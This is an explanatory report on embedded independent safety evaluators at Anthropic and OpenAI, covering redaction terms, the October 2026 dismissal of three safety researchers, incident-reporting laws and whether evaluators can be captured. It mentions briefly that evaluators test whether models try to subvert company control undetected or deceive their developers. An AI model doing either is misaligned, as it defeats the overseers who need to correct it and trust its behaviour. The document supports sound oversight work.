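Anthropic was the first of the two companies to let such a team in. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that material and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto what they publish.

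Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 illustrates what access to private information can add. The public version stated that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than the company was.

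OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Altman pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements for four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will look for signs that models try to subvert the company's control over them, and whether anyone would detect it (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the terms).
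- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a research group, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns.

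Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the pilot's partners credible and is glad that OpenAI started it without being forced to. But he concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's pledge, and thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

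The publication terms matter as much as the access. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that it declined.

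That last rule protects OpenAI from a mistaken or malicious employee, and Sutskever's memo shows how unreliable second-hand information can be. But many events in this history left little record beyond what people said to one another. An assessor who is told about a misleading remark to the board might have no document to check that account against.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security hole but makes less sense for a broken promise, which nobody can exploit in the meantime.

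### The October dismissals

Embedded assessors depend on staff being willing to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported the company's first explanation.

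The three replied a week later in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

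OpenAI answered on 9 October that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and added that its work required "a high degree of trust". It did not describe the information or how they had mishandled it.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company could give this explanation whether its staff had really leaked secrets or it wanted to punish awkward researchers. Korbak's account and OpenAI's overlap, because both concern how he shared information.

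The effect on other staff depends more on whether they can tell what is safe to say than on who is right. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes the letter, in which the three claim that former colleagues are now "afraid to speak and operate" as they had until the week before. The three have a stake in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable, because an employee who doesn't know which disclosure to METR went too far will probably disclose less.

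A small change in people's willingness to report problems can matter a lot. Suppose 50 people know about a problem and each has an independent 4% chance of reporting it to an outsider. The chance that at least one does is about 87%. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 39%.

All three researchers spoke publicly within about a week of the first report, so OpenAI has not silenced everyone who leaves. But they had already lost their jobs, so their speaking out is weak evidence about colleagues who still have something to lose.

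### What the law requires

California, New York and the EU have all written incident-reporting rules for the largest developers. The table gives the rules as enacted.

| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Who gets the report | Protection for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office, or another suitable authority in urgent cases | Covers staff responsible for the most serious risks; large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel |
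| New York's RAISE Act, taking effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | The state | None of its own, but general state labour law applies |
| The EU's AI Act, with duties for the most capable models since August 2025 | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office | The EU's general whistleblower rules, extended to breaches of the Act from August 2026 |

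These deadlines start only when somebody at the company discovers the incident, or concludes that one has occurred, so they don't help with problems that nobody has noticed. The reports go to officials, and California exempts them from its public records law, so the state could know about an incident long before the public does.

Many of the events at OpenAI that outsiders would have wanted to know about would not clearly qualify as "critical safety incidents" under California law. The term covers things like deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It does not cover a chief executive misinforming his board. A skipped safety review is a closer case. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so an employee could report the skipped review as a breach even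 if it had harmed nobody.

California law protects such an employee if she reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not cover disclosures to newspapers or outside evaluators such as METR, so it would be little help to a researcher punished for talking too freely to METR. EU rules protect some public disclosures, mainly where official channels have failed or the public is in imminent danger.

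### Can a company capture its evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisors away, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. He also thinks METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would have to withdraw from an audit.

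METR's finances are a partial answer. METR says it is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest. But developers also give it access to their models and free use of them, and it can't do much of its work without that. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies provided their most capable internal models and then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Even an honest evaluator in that position might avoid a dispute it would otherwise have raised.

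The earlier example shows how withholding findings would make a clean report less informative. Suppose an embedded assessor finds half of all serious hidden events and raises a false alarm in 2% of months. A clean monthly report would lower a reader's estimate of the chance of such an event from 1% to about 0.5%. If the terms of access kept 60% of real findings out of public reports, a clean report would lower it only to about 0.8%. The right to disclose redactions would offset some of this loss, because readers could see that a report with a large gap isn't clean.

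Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators get poor access or few resources, or if their findings carry little weight in the company's decisions. Outside pressure can help with all three problems. Altman made his pledge in public, so Mowshowitz and NPR could compare it with the agreements OpenAI signed. If Anthropic threw METR out, reporters would ask why. Letting an arrangement lapse quietly would be easier. OpenAI's shortest pilot ends after six weeks, and critics would need to notice if nobody renewed it.

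METR's latest report on Anthropic has already led to one such attempt at pressure. Because METR could reveal that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, outsiders knew to ask for it. Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, requested the full version. Anthropic refused on 4 December, again because publication could help its competitors. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this was no reason to withhold the report from a committee that would keep it confidential. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that companies were putting competition ahead of public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.
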